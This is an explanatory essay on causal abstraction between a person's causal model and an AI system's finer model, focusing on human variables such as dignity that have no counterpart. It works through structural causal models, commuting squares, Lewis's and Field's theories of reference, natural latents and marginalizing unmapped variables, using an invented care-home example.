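# Causal abstractions that cover only some of a human's variables

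## Causal models, abstraction maps and a worked example

Causal abstraction is the study of when a detailed causal model and a coarse causal model of the same system make predictions that agree. A common example is a gas, which a physicist can describe by the motion of every molecule or by temperature and pressure. Either description can be used to predict what happens when someone heats the container. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lists applications to weather patterns, human brains and deep learning. In deep learning, the detailed model is the neural network itself, and the coarse one is an algorithm that a person can follow.

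A person and an AI system can be related in a similar way. Let the human model, H, be a causal model of how a person thinks the world works. The AI model, L, is much finer, and is either the AI system's own model of the world or the network that implements it. The variables of L determine the values of some of the person's variables, the mapped variables M. The person's other variables, the unmapped variables N, have no definite counterpart in L. Someone who hands a decision to an AI system may care most about something for which the system has no variable. The usual definitions of causal abstraction give little help in that case, because most of them assume that every coarse variable corresponds to something in the finer model.

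### Structural causal models

The formalism comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model consists of:

- endogenous variables, whose values the model explains;
- exogenous variables, or noise, which stand for influences from outside the model;
- one equation for each endogenous variable, $X_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}(X_i), E_i)$, where $\mathrm{pa}(X_i)$, the parents of $X_i$, are the endogenous variables that affect it directly and $E_i$ is its noise;
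- a probability distribution over the noise.

The model's causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children, and normally has no cycles. Once the noise variables are set, the equations determine every other variable, so all the randomness comes from the noise.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use a room with a window and two light bulbs. $B_1$ and $B_2$ record whether each bulb is on, and Light records whether the room is bright:

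$$B_1 = E_1, \qquad B_2 = E_2, \qquad \mathit{Light} = \mathrm{OR}(B_1, B_2, E_3)$$

The three noise variables are independent fair coin flips, and $E_3$ can represent daylight. The room is dark only when all three are 0, so it is bright with probability 7/8.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear, because X no longer depends on its parents. Taking the first bulb out of its socket is do($B_1$ = 0), and the room is then bright with probability 3/4.

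Setting a variable differs from observing it. If someone walks in and finds the room bright, the probability that the first bulb is on rises from 1/2 to 4/7. Someone who makes the room bright with a floodlight (an addition to the original example) carries out do(Light = 1). That person learns nothing about the bulbs, and the probability stays at 1/2, because the intervention replaces the equation that determined Light from the bulbs.

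The same gap can appear when reasoning forwards, from cause to effect. With independent coins, the probability of a bright room is 3/4 whether we find the first bulb off or remove it. Suppose instead that one switch controls both bulbs, so that $E_1 = E_2$. Finding the first bulb off then implies that the second is off too, and the probability of a bright room falls to 1/2. Removing the first bulb gives no information about the second, so the probability remains 3/4.

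Pearl ranks causal questions in three layers, which *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) describes as observing, acting and imagining. Imagining covers counterfactual questions, such as what Y would have been, given what did happen, if X had been different. A model that is sufficient for answering the questions in one layer is also sufficient for the layers below it, but generally not for those above. Definitions of causal abstraction mostly concern acting.

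Rubenstein and colleagues also count the set of allowed interventions as part of the model. In their room, people can only take out bulbs; they cannot reach the switch or cover the window. The set therefore contains do($B_1$ = 0), do($B_2$ = 0), the two together, and the null intervention ∅, which changes nothing. The set matters because whether two models agree depends on the interventions under which one compares them.

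### Exact transformations

An abstraction map τ takes each state of L, meaning a value for every one of its variables, to a state of H. It carries probabilities along: the probability of a state of H is the total probability of all the states of L that τ sends there. A second map, ω, takes each allowed intervention on L to an allowed intervention on H. For any intervention i on L there are then two routes to a distribution over the human variables, as Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain:

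```
intervention i on L      ---->   distribution over states of L
        |                                    |
        | ω                                  | τ
        v                                    v
intervention ω(i) on H   ---->   distribution over states of H
```

Going right and then down, one intervenes on L, works out the result from its equations and translates that result with τ. Going down and then right, one translates the intervention with ω and works out the result from the equations of H. H is an exact transformation of L if both routes end at the same distribution for every allowed i:

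$$\tau\big(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = P_H^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}$$

Mathematicians say that the square commutes. The definition also requires ω to preserve order and to be surjective, which means that it reaches every allowed intervention on H. Nine years after the definition appeared, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still starts from the same square.

A linear case from the 2017 paper shows the square at work. L has variables $W_1, \dots, W_n$, which are pure noise, and $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$, with $Z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_j + F_i$, where the $F_i$ are noise. H keeps only the two averages, $\widehat{W}$ and $\widehat{Z}$. If every column of the matrix A sums to the same number a, then adding up the equations for the Z's and dividing by m gives

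$$\widehat{Z} = \frac{an}{m}\,\widehat{W} + \widehat{F}$$

where $\widehat{F}$ is the average of the $F_i$. Whoever sets all the W's needs to know only their average to predict the average of the Z's, and the two routes agree. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m. Beckers and Halpern, who restate the example, have an/m, which is right.)

The allowed interventions here set all the W's at once, or all the Z's, or both. Setting $W_1$ alone would fix one term of the average and let the others vary randomly. No intervention on $\widehat{W}$ has that effect, so the transformation would no longer be exact if setting $W_1$ alone were allowed. Beckers and Halpern make the same point with 99 voters in three blocs, where the members of a bloc respond alike to two advertisements. A model of bloc totals works well if the only interventions are choices of which advertisements to run,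 but it is unclear what setting a single voter's vote would correspond to at the level of blocs.

Because ω is surjective, if every intervention on L stands for a physical action that someone can perform, then every allowed intervention on H corresponds to at least one such action. The online exposition *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* motivates this condition with a practical problem. An algorithm for detecting agents inside a system relies on experiments on variables such as decisions and utilities, but the experimenter has only the raw computational graph of a training run. Until the experimenter knows which weights to edit and how, an intervention on "the agent's utility" has no definite meaning.

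### Why ω must preserve order

Some interventions extend others, as removing both bulbs extends removing only the first. Rubenstein and colleagues write i ≤ j when j sets every variable that i sets, to the same values, and possibly others. The null intervention sets no variables, so it is below all others. The map ω preserves order if i ≤ j always implies ω(i) ≤ ω(j).

Two small examples in the paper by Rubenstein and colleagues show that matching distributions do not guarantee this. In both, L has three variables, $X_1 = E_1$, $X_2 = E_2$ and $X_3 = X_1 + X_2 + E_3$, and H has two, which τ computes as $Y_1 = X_1 + X_2$ and $Y_2 = X_3$.

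Suppose first that the noise cancels, with $E_2 = -E_1$. Without intervention, $X_1 + X_2$ is always 0. Under do($X_2$ = 0) the sum becomes $E_1$ and varies, and under do($X_1$ = 0, $X_2$ = 0) it is 0 again. Let H have the equations $Y_1 = F_1$ and $Y_2 = Y_1 + F_2$, where $F_1$ has the distribution of $E_1$ and $F_2$ that of $E_3$. Every distribution matches if we pair L without intervention with H under do($Y_1$ = 0), and L under do($X_2$ = 0) with H without intervention. But this pairing represents the absence of an intervention in L as an intervention in H, and do($X_2$ = 0) as no intervention at all.

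Requiring ω to send the null intervention to the null intervention is not enough to fix this, as the other example shows. Here $E_1$ is always 1, and H has $Y_1 = 1 + F_1$, with $F_1$ distributed like $E_2$. Under do($X_2$ = 0) the sum is 1, so ω sends this intervention to do($Y_1$ = 1). It sends do($X_1$ = 0, $X_2$ = 0) to do($Y_1$ = 0). All the distributions match again. But in L one can get from the first intervention to the second by also setting $X_1$ to 0, whereas in H one would first have to undo do($Y_1$ = 1). A person who planned with H would wrongly conclude that setting $X_2$ to 0 had ruled out the second intervention.

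When ω preserves order, a second square also commutes. This means that after any intervention, further interventions on L and their translations in H still lead to matching distributions. A person can then use H to plan several steps ahead, as well as to predict the effect of a single action.

Exactness remains a weak condition when it covers only a few interventions and noise settings. Beckers and Halpern show this by taking two unrelated models, allowing only the null intervention in each, and fixing each model's noise at a single value. Each model then has only one possible state, so a map that sends everything to the other model's one state makes each an exact transformation of the other. They therefore define stricter conditions. A *uniform transformation* must be exact for every distribution over the noise of L, given a suitable distribution over the noise of H. A *τ-abstraction* must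 also have a surjective τ, and τ must determine ω, so that nobody can pick a convenient ω by hand.

### Two kinds of left-over variable

Models at different levels of detail rarely match variable for variable, and either side may have some to spare.

On the AI side, many variables in L play no part in computing any human variable. These form the remainder, which the theory has long allowed for. Zennaro (2022) reviews the competing definitions in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* and gives the example of a detailed model in which smoking causes tar deposits and tar deposits cause cancer. The coarse model includes only smoking and cancer. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as perhaps the paradigmatic notion, sorts the low-level variables into a group for each high-level variable, plus one further group to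 marginalize away. Marginalizing variables away means removing them by substituting their equations into those of their effects. Geiger and colleagues use the same extra group and call its members "forgotten". *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) puts a dummy with no equation of its own in their place, so that a test can still include interventions on them.

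H may contain variables that cannot be derived from anything in L. In Zennaro's example, the coarse model has a variable for environmental factors, which affects both smoking and cancer, but the detailed model has no such variable. Most definitions exclude this case by requiring some map to be surjective, though they differ over which. If the map between variables is surjective, every variable in H corresponds to at least one variable in L. If the map between values is also surjective, every value of every variable in H comes from some state of L. Geiger and colleagues require both, as does *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics*.

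Beckers and Halpern require τ to be surjective in order to exclude cases like the following. Suppose we add to any model a variable X\* that is a parent of all the others. When X\* = 1, the original equations hold, and when X\* = 0, entirely different equations hold. The map τ copies the state of the original model and appends X\* = 1. As long as the allowed interventions leave X\* alone, the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, even though its states with X\* = 0 have no counterpart in the original, which is supposedly the finer model. Beckers and Halpern write that this "doesn't sound right (at least to us)".

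The objection is fair as a point about the word "abstraction", since a summary of L cannot contain more than L does. But a person's model of the world is not a summary of an AI system's model. People had a concept of dignity before there were any AI models, and whether it can be computed from a given L depends on that L. If it can't, the surjectivity requirement excludes the pair of models from the definition, but the person still has to deal with the AI system.

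Rubenstein and colleagues do not require τ to be surjective, so H can include an unmapped variable. But ω must still be surjective, so H may allow an intervention that sets that variable only if some allowed intervention on L has the matching effect. None of the allowed interventions sets X\*, so this restriction does not affect it.

Schooltink and Zennaro define the partial map separately and call it an embedding. They select some variables from the detailed model and some from the coarse model, and require surjectivity only between the two selections. The causal graphs must also agree once everything outside the selections is removed. In their example, the coarse model describes an ecosystem with human hunters, predators, deer and squirrels, and a detailed study covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. The study yields three of the four coarse variables. The berry bushes are remainder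 and the predators are unmapped, so both models have left-over variables. Schooltink and Zennaro also have a second study, which counts wolves and eagles, and they aim to merge the two studies. Someone whose AI system lacks a variable may have no such second source.

### The running example

The following example and its numbers are invented. An elderly woman may move to a care home, and her family is thinking about how the move would affect her. The human model has four variables, each with the values 0 and 1.

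| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | Parents | Probability of the value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | she moves to a care home | none | left open, since A is the decision |
| S | she is safe | A | 0.9 if A = 1; 0.4 if A = 0 |
| D | she keeps her dignity | A | 0.3 if A = 1; 0.8 if A = 0 |
| C | she says she is content | S, D | 0.9 if S = D = 1; 0.5 if exactly one of them is 1; 0.1 if neither is |

Given A, the variables S and D are independent. To turn the table into structural equations, let $E_S$, $E_D$ and $E_C$ be independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not:

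$$S = \mathbf{1}[E_S < 0.4 + 0.5A]$$
$$D = \mathbf{1}[E_D < 0.8 - 0.5A]$$
$$C = \mathbf{1}[E_C < 0.1 + 0.4(S + D)]$$

A is equal to its own noise, $A = E_A$, until somebody sets it. (Other equations would give the same probabilities, and would differ from these only in their answers to counterfactual questions.)

The family's utility is U = S + 2D, so her dignity (D) counts twice as much as her safety (S). What she says about her contentment is not part of U, but it is evidence about her dignity and safety.

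The AI model L is far larger. It might include address records, readings from a fall detector, the words she speaks and thousands of other things. The abstraction map τ computes A, S and C from the state of L, but no computation on that state yields D. The mapped set is M = {A, S, C}, the unmapped set is N = {D}, and the remainder is everything in L that τ does not use.

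## What counts as a counterpart for a human variable

In the running example, no computation on the state of L yields D, the variable for the woman's dignity. To assess that claim, we need a standard for what would count as yielding D, and the strictest definitions of causal abstraction contain one.

### Clusters and forgotten variables

Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, with one nonempty group for each human variable and one further group, possibly empty, that is marginalized away. The map τ has a separate piece for each human variable, which computes that variable from its group alone. In the running example, the address records might form the group for A, the fall detector's readings the group for S, and the woman's recorded words the group for C.

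As in any τ-abstraction, τ determines how interventions translate, and here every possible intervention on H must be the translation of some intervention on L. An intervention that fixes some variables of L is compatible with a set of states of L, and τ maps these to a set of human states. If that set is exactly the human states in which S = 1, with every combination of the other human variables present, the intervention translates to do(S = 1). If it contains all human states, the intervention translates to the null intervention. Many interventions on L give a set of neither kind, and these have no translation.

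Geiger and colleagues express the same idea as an *alignment*. An alignment has a non-empty cell $\Pi_X$ for each human variable X, a cell $\Pi_\bot$ for the forgotten variables, and for each X a surjective map $\pi_X$ from settings of the cell to values of X. This map may be partial, meaning that some settings have no translation. For example, a fall detector with a flat battery might give readings that correspond to neither S = 1 nor S = 0. Beckers and Halpern instead require maps that are defined everywhere. If L ends up in a state without a translation, Geiger and colleagues normally count the commuting square as broken.

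An alignment therefore allows low-level variables without a human counterpart, but not human variables without a low-level one, so D would need a non-empty cell. Geiger and colleagues also show that an alignment breaks down into marginalizing variables, merging variables and merging values. All three operations remove detail from L, and none can produce a variable that L lacks.

A human variable belongs in M if it can have a cell and a map that, together with those of the other mapped variables, satisfy the commuting square. Otherwise it belongs in N. A cell and a surjective map are not enough, because any cell with at least two settings has a surjective map onto {0, 1}. For example, someone could set D = 1 whenever the woman's thermostat shows an even number. This is formally a valid alignment, but it breaks the square. In H, D depends on the move and affects what she says, while the thermostat's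 parity does neither.

### The pointers problem

People's values often depend on variables they never observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) models a person as an agent who has a causal model of the world and maximizes expected utility. Most variables in that model, such as trees and other people's happiness, are *latent*, meaning the person infers them from sense data. The person's utility depends mostly on these latent variables.

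The person cares about the actual values of the latent variables but may never learn them. Someone can hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. An AI system that relies on the person's estimates can go badly wrong. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with visible mass graves low but does not notice graves that the pictures don't show. The system concludes that people prefer mass killings to go unreported. Asking the person to rank the system's actions instead does not solve this, because people cannot foresee all the consequences, and their model cannot represent some actions at all. Premodern thinkers, for instance, might have had no way to represent genetic engineering.

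The pointers problem is to find out which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" should mean. An AI system that adopts the human model inherits its poor predictions. If the system keeps its own model, the person's utility function may lack some of its inputs. For example, L supplies S but not D, so the family's utility function lacks an input.

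Wentworth does not think that all latent variables are like this. Trees follow a recurring pattern, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. There is probably no such pattern to find for ghosts. Constructive abstraction gives "correspond" a definite meaning, but it treats all failures alike, even though a human variable can fail to correspond for different reasons.

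### Nothing in the AI model varies with it

The simplest failure is that L contains nothing that tracks the variable. Tracking a variable requires more than predicting it. The address records predict D to some extent, since the move makes D = 1 less likely. But of ten women who move, about three keep their dignity, and the address is the same for all ten. A counterpart of D would have to differ between those three and the other seven. If nothing in L differs between them when A, S and C are the same, D belongs in N.

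This verdict applies only to L. A system with other sensors or other training data might contain a counterpart, in which case D would move to M. L itself may already contain one, but nobody has found the right function. So variables are often placed in N after a failed search, which doesn't prove that they have no counterpart.

One of the reviews printed below *The Pointers Problem* describes a design that would rule out this failure. The AI system starts with the person's set of possible world states and a reward for each, and leaves the laws that connect one state to the next partly open. It then considers only hypotheses that come with an *interpretation map*. This map sends every state of the hypothesis to one of the person's states and, much like τ, must agree with the dynamics of both the hypothesis and the person's model. Each state of the hypothesis gets the reward of the person's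 state it maps to. Every admissible L then has a counterpart for every human variable, so N is always empty.

The drawback is that a hypothesis that predicts very well but has no variable D for dignity is inadmissible as it stands. Someone could repair it by adding D and its equation from H. But then all of the system's information about D would come from the family, so it could judge no better than they can whether the move would harm her dignity.

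### The concept rests on a false belief

Sometimes a variable has no counterpart because the person is wrong about the world. Suppose we add to the running example that the woman believes her late husband's ghost lives in the house, and that she does not want to leave him there alone. Her model has a variable for the ghost's company. This variable goes into N, as D does, but better sensors would not provide a counterpart for it.

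Other false beliefs contain more that can help identify a counterpart. Philosophers of science have had the same difficulty with terms from discarded theories, and David Lewis (1970) gives a general method for handling it in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. A new theory introduces new terms in sentences that also contain terms people already understand. Lewis replaces each new term with a variable and asks which things would make the theory true if they took the variables' places. He later illustrated this in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* with a detective who tells a story about X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, they are the people the detective was talking about.

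If nothing fits the theory, its terms name nothing. Lewis's example is phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. But if a theory is only slightly wrong, some things may fit a slightly weaker or corrected version of it, and Lewis calls these a *near-realization*. (Writers on causal abstraction use "realization" for something else.) He suggests that the terms might name whatever comes closest to fitting the theory, if it comes close enough. For simplicity, he then sets near-realizations aside and proposes to treat the weaker theory as the one that introduced the terms.

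The method also applies to a human model. A, S and C serve as the old terms, because τ already interprets them, and D is the new term. In H, D has probability 0.8 at home and 0.3 in a care home, is independent of S given A, and raises the probability of C by 0.4. Suppose some version of L contained a variable for which all this held, except that the two probabilities were 0.75 and 0.35. Few people would conclude that dignity does not exist. The family would correct the two probabilities in H, and D would go into M with the corrected equation.

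Lewis also observes that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing. The same is true of H. The more the family claims about dignity, the fewer candidates can fit, and if the family insists on every detail, there may be none.

A rival view in philosophy is that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. Hao writes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that descriptive accounts don't easily explain how terms keep their reference when theories change, and that critics say the causal account makes reference too easy. For sorting human variables, the second problem seems worse to me.

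If "the ghost" refers to whatever makes the woman talk about a ghost, it may refer to creaking stairs, but the stairs are not what she wants to keep company.

Lewis gives no threshold for how near a candidate must be to count as a counterpart, and neither H nor L contains one. In the discussion of the pointers problem, one commenter argued that nobody should impose a general rule from outside, because how to resolve a mismatch depends on the person's own preferences. The commenter added that people have long experience of valuing things that turn out not to exist, and that an AI system should learn how they would, on reflection, want to deal with this. The reply in the same thread was that a general method for finding counterparts probably does exist, as long as it is allowed to report an error when there is none, though there is no obviously correct way to handle these errors.

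The two positions are fairly compatible. Whether anything in L fits the claims about D is a factual question that someone can answer without knowing what the family wants. But what the woman would want once she accepted that there is no ghost depends on her. She might drop the concern, or she might realize that she minded leaving the house where they had lived together, and L may well have a counterpart for that.

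### Several candidates fit equally well

L may also contain too many candidates. Lewis holds that the terms of a theory name nothing if more than one set of things fits it, since any choice between them would be arbitrary. He accepts this consequence because scientists can reasonably hope that only one set will fit a good theory.

Hartry Field took a different view in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Newtonian physics has a single quantity called mass. Relativity has two quantities that the word could refer to: proper mass, which is the same for all observers, and relativistic mass, which increases with speed. At 60 percent of the speed of light, an object's relativistic mass is 25 percent greater than its proper mass. At everyday speeds the difference is far too small to notice, so Newtonian practice gave no reason to prefer one quantity to the other. The *Routledge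 Encyclopedia of Philosophy* summarizes Field's position as the view that the Newtonians' word "mass" partially referred to both quantities, without determinately referring to either.

Partial reference suits human variables better than the conclusion that the word names nothing. Suppose L had two candidates for D, one recording whether the woman decides how to spend her day and the other whether she can wash and dress in private. If the two have the same value in every state that can arise at home or in a care home, then the choice of which one τ uses makes no difference to the family's decision, and D can go into M.

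Now a relative suggests a live-in carer. With a carer in the house, the woman might still decide how to spend her day but lose her privacy. The two candidates would then have different values, and H does not specify which of them is dignity, because the family never had to distinguish them. Once this option is among the allowed interventions, D has no definite value and belongs in N. Statements about D that are true on either candidate still hold. For example, if both candidates are less likely to be 1 with a carer than without, the family can say that a carer puts her dignity at risk.

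Whether a variable counts as mapped can depend on the range of situations under consideration. Rivat's *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* proposes something similar for physics, selecting terms according to whether one can specify what they refer to within the range where the theory is empirically accurate. This is a problem for AI systems, which may generate options outside the range that people have in mind.

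### The only candidate shares a cluster

Two human variables may each have a good candidate in L, but an alignment cannot include both candidates if they share low-level variables, because it cannot place one low-level variable in two cells.

Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object with velocity v, height h and mass m. The coarse model contains its kinetic energy, K = ½mv², and its potential energy, P = 9.81mh. An intervention that sets only the mass translates to the null intervention in the coarse model, because suitable velocities and heights can still yield every pair of energies at any positive mass. But setting the mass does affect the energies. If v and h are both 1, doubling the mass doubles K and P, so the coarse model without any intervention cannot match every choice of m. Beckers and Halpern make the two models agree by allowing only interventions that set all three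 low-level variables together, which means that K and P can also only be set together.

The paper's other example is a grid of 100 × 100 black and white pixels. One coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. No intervention on the pixels can fix one count and leave the other free to take any value. A single count of the black pixels in the two halves together avoids this problem.

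In neural networks overlap is the normal case, since researchers think that networks represent a concept across many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Geiger and colleagues call the ban on overlapping clusters a shortcoming of earlier theory, and they get around it by changing coordinates. In one of their examples, two bits $X_1$ and $X_2$ feed into two neurons by way of a 20° rotation:

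$$Y_1 \approx 0.94\,X_1 + 0.34\,X_2, \qquad Y_2 \approx -0.34\,X_1 + 0.94\,X_2$$

Each neuron depends on both bits, so neither neuron can serve as the cell for one bit. But $0.94\,Y_1 - 0.34\,Y_2$ recovers $X_1$, and $0.34\,Y_1 + 0.94\,Y_2$ recovers $X_2$, so undoing the rotation gives each bit its own cell. This change of coordinates is a *bijective translation*, which means it pairs the old and new states one to one. Geiger and colleagues prove that a bijective translation always yields an exact transformation.

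The two energies can be separated in the same way. If speeds are never negative and masses are always positive, then K, P and m together determine v and h, so they can replace v, h and m as coordinates. K and P then have their own cells, and m becomes one of the forgotten variables. Setting K to a value k means setting the velocity to $\sqrt{2k/m}$, which depends on m, whereas an ordinary intervention would set v to a constant. Geiger and colleagues therefore extend the theory to *interventionals*, which turn a variable's old equation into a new one.

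No change of coordinates can separate the two pixel counts, because some pairs of values, such as 5,000 and 0, never occur. Even when all pairs occur, separation may be impossible. Beckers and Halpern describe three bits from which a coarse model computes $Y_1 = \mathrm{OR}(X_1, X_3)$ and $Y_2 = \mathrm{OR}(X_2, X_3)$. For $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to become separate coordinates, the eight low-level states would have to divide evenly among the four pairs of values, but five states give (1, 1) and only one gives each of the other pairs.

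If a change of coordinates works, both human variables go into M. Otherwise, the person has to merge the two variables, accept that they can only be set together, or keep one and move the other to N. The models do not determine which one to keep, so the same H and L may have more than one reasonable M.

Suppose the only candidate counterpart for D lay in the recordings of the woman's speech, which already serve as the cell for C. Setting D would require editing her words, which would also set C. But in H, do(D = 1) does not fix C, which has a probability of 0.9 if she is safe and 0.5 if she is not. D would have to stay in N, unless new coordinates could separate, say, her tone of voice from her answer.

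### When a counterpart is guaranteed

So far, deciding whether each variable has a counterpart has required inspecting L. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a person could know in advance that another agent's model contains a counterpart. They point to evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies, for example, learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings beforehand. But two models can make identical predictions with entirely different internal variables, so guaranteeing a counterpart requires further conditions.

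Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of the world, $\Lambda_H$ a latent variable of the person, and $\Lambda_L$ a latent variable of the AI system. The theorem assumes two things:

- *Agreement on observables:* both models give $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same joint distribution.
- *Mediation:* in each model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent variable, which therefore accounts for everything the two have to do with each other.

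Under these assumptions, $\Lambda_H$ is guaranteed to be a function of $\Lambda_L$, for any latent variable $\Lambda_L$ the AI system might use, if and only if $\Lambda_H$ also satisfies *redundancy*. This means that each observable alone determines $\Lambda_H$, so that $\Lambda_H = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately one. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion carry almost no information about those in a distant one.

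The proof is short in the exact case. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given any value of $\Lambda_L$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But these two are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself must be constant. So each value of $\Lambda_L$ leaves only one possible value of $\Lambda_H$. For the other direction, the AI system might use $X_1$ as its latent variable, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$. A guarantee must cover this case, so $X_1$ alone has to determine $\Lambda_H$. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

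The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about a variable. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The same side almost always comes up more often in the second batch, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the side Carol noted. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Someone who thinks only in terms of "usually heads" or "usually tails" can thus read that variable off a model that contains only the bias.

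D falls far short of this standard. Its only effect in H is C, what the woman says about her contentment. If she stays at home, learning C reduces the uncertainty about D only from 0.72 bits to 0.65 bits. Redundancy would require two separate observations that each reduce it to nearly zero.

When the conditions fail, the theorem no longer guarantees a counterpart, but one may still exist. The AI system might represent dignity anyway, and we can find out only by examining L. The assumption that the human and the AI system agree on observables can also fail, since people turn to AI systems partly because the systems predict better than they do. The theorem covers what one can compute from a model's latent variables, but not interventions. A human variable that is a function of L's variables, even one as well behaved as temperature, must therefore still pass the commuting-square test before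 it counts as mapped.

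## Removing the unmapped variables and matching what is left

The commuting square compares two distributions over the states of the coarse model. If the coarse model is H, each state includes a value of D. But τ computes only A, S and C, so one distribution is over four variables and the other is over three. To use the square with a partial map, we need a human model that contains only the variables in M.

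The first step is to marginalize the unmapped variables in H, which gives the *reduced human model*, a causal model of the mapped variables alone. The second is to ask whether the reduced human model is an exact transformation of L. Both steps rest on published results, but the combination has no name in the papers those results come from. Schooltink and Zennaro's embeddings are closely related, since they also compare two models after removing everything outside a selection from each.

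### Removing a variable by substitution

In H, D appears only in the equation for C. Substituting D's own equation there gives

$$C = \mathbf{1}\big[E_C < 0.1 + 0.4\,(S + \mathbf{1}[E_D < 0.8 - 0.5A])\big]$$

The equation for D then disappears from the model. Its noise $E_D$ stays and becomes part of the noise of C. The equation for C now also contains A, so the causal graph gains a direct arrow from A to C. Averaging over the noise gives

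$$P(C = 1 \mid A, S) = 0.1 + 0.4\,S + 0.4\,P(D = 1 \mid A)$$

| P(C = 1 given A and S) | S = 1 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 (care home) | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| A = 0 (own home) | 0.82 | 0.42 |

In H, the move affects what the woman says only through her safety and her dignity. In the reduced model, the move lowers the probability that she says she is content by 0.2 at either level of safety, and no variable in the model accounts for the drop. The new arrow from A to C is easy to overlook if we set only A and look only at C, because the gain in safety and the loss of dignity cancel, leaving the probability at 0.58 wherever she lives. We can detect the arrow by looking at S and C together, or by setting S as well.

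Rubenstein and colleagues prove two theorems about when the smaller model is an exact transformation of the larger one. Theorem 9 covers variables without children. Such a variable doesn't appear on the right-hand side of any equation, so deleting it doesn't affect the other variables. Interventions may set the variable, and ω drops it from them. If C were the unmapped variable, do(S = 1, C = 1) would become do(S = 1), and do(C = 1) would become the null intervention.

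Theorem 10 covers variables that no allowed intervention sets. They may have children, but the model must have no cycles. The proof uses the substitution shown above. For any values of the noise, the substitution leaves the values of A, S and C unchanged, even under interventions on the other variables. For instance, do(S = 1) replaces the equation for S but not those for D and C, so the order of substituting and setting S doesn't matter. Every intervention translates to itself.

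D has a child, so only Theorem 10 can apply, and it requires that nobody sets D. If do(D = 1) were allowed, it would raise the probability of C = 1 in H to 0.9 when she is safe and 0.5 when she is not, wherever she lives. No intervention in the reduced model has this effect, because setting C fixes what she says, and setting A or S leaves the probabilities in the table unchanged.

If N contains several variables, one can remove them one at a time, in any order. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2016) shows that removing one group and then another gives the same result as removing both at once. It also shows that marginalization preserves the answers to counterfactual questions about the remaining variables, which Rubenstein and colleagues do not discuss.

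The two theorems explain why scientists can study part of a larger system. A scientist can ignore the effects of the part under study, merge intermediate steps into a single mechanism, and treat outside causes as noise. We can ignore the remainder of L for the same reason, as long as no allowed intervention sets a remainder variable that affects the mapped ones.

### Removing a common cause

In the running example, D is an intermediate step between A and C. Removing a common cause of two mapped variables has a further consequence. Consider a variant in which the woman stays at home, so A = 0, and her dignity also affects her safety. (She might ring for help more readily when people treat her with respect.) D is still 1 with probability 0.8. If D = 1, she is safe with probability 0.5, and if D = 0, she is never safe. Overall she is safe with probability 0.4, as before. After substitution,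 the two remaining equations are

$$S = \mathbf{1}\big[E_S < 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[E_D < 0.8]\big]$$
$$C = \mathbf{1}\big[E_C < 0.1 + 0.4\,(S + \mathbf{1}[E_D < 0.8])\big]$$

The noise of S and the noise of C both contain $E_D$, so they are now correlated. A family that finds her safe can infer that she has kept her dignity, so P(C = 1 | S = 1) = 0.9. A family that makes her safe, for instance by installing handrails, learns nothing about her dignity, so D is still 1 with probability 0.8, and P(C = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.82.

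A double-headed arrow between S and C in the causal graph represents this shared noise. Bongers and colleagues give general rules for drawing the new graph. One remaining variable gets an arrow to another if the old graph has a directed path from the first to the second that passes only through removed variables. Two remaining variables get a double-headed arrow if a removed variable leads to both of them only through removed variables. The rules can produce too many arrows because effects sometimes cancel. In one of their examples, $X_3 = X_1$ and $X_2 = X_1 - X_3$. Removing $X_3$ leaves $X_2 = 0$, which does not depend on $X_1$.

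Rubenstein and colleagues allow correlated noise in their definition of a causal model. They point out that Theorem 10 would fail if it required independent noise, as most definitions do. A reduced human model may therefore not meet definitions of abstraction that assume independent noise, even if the original human model did.

### What marginalization loses

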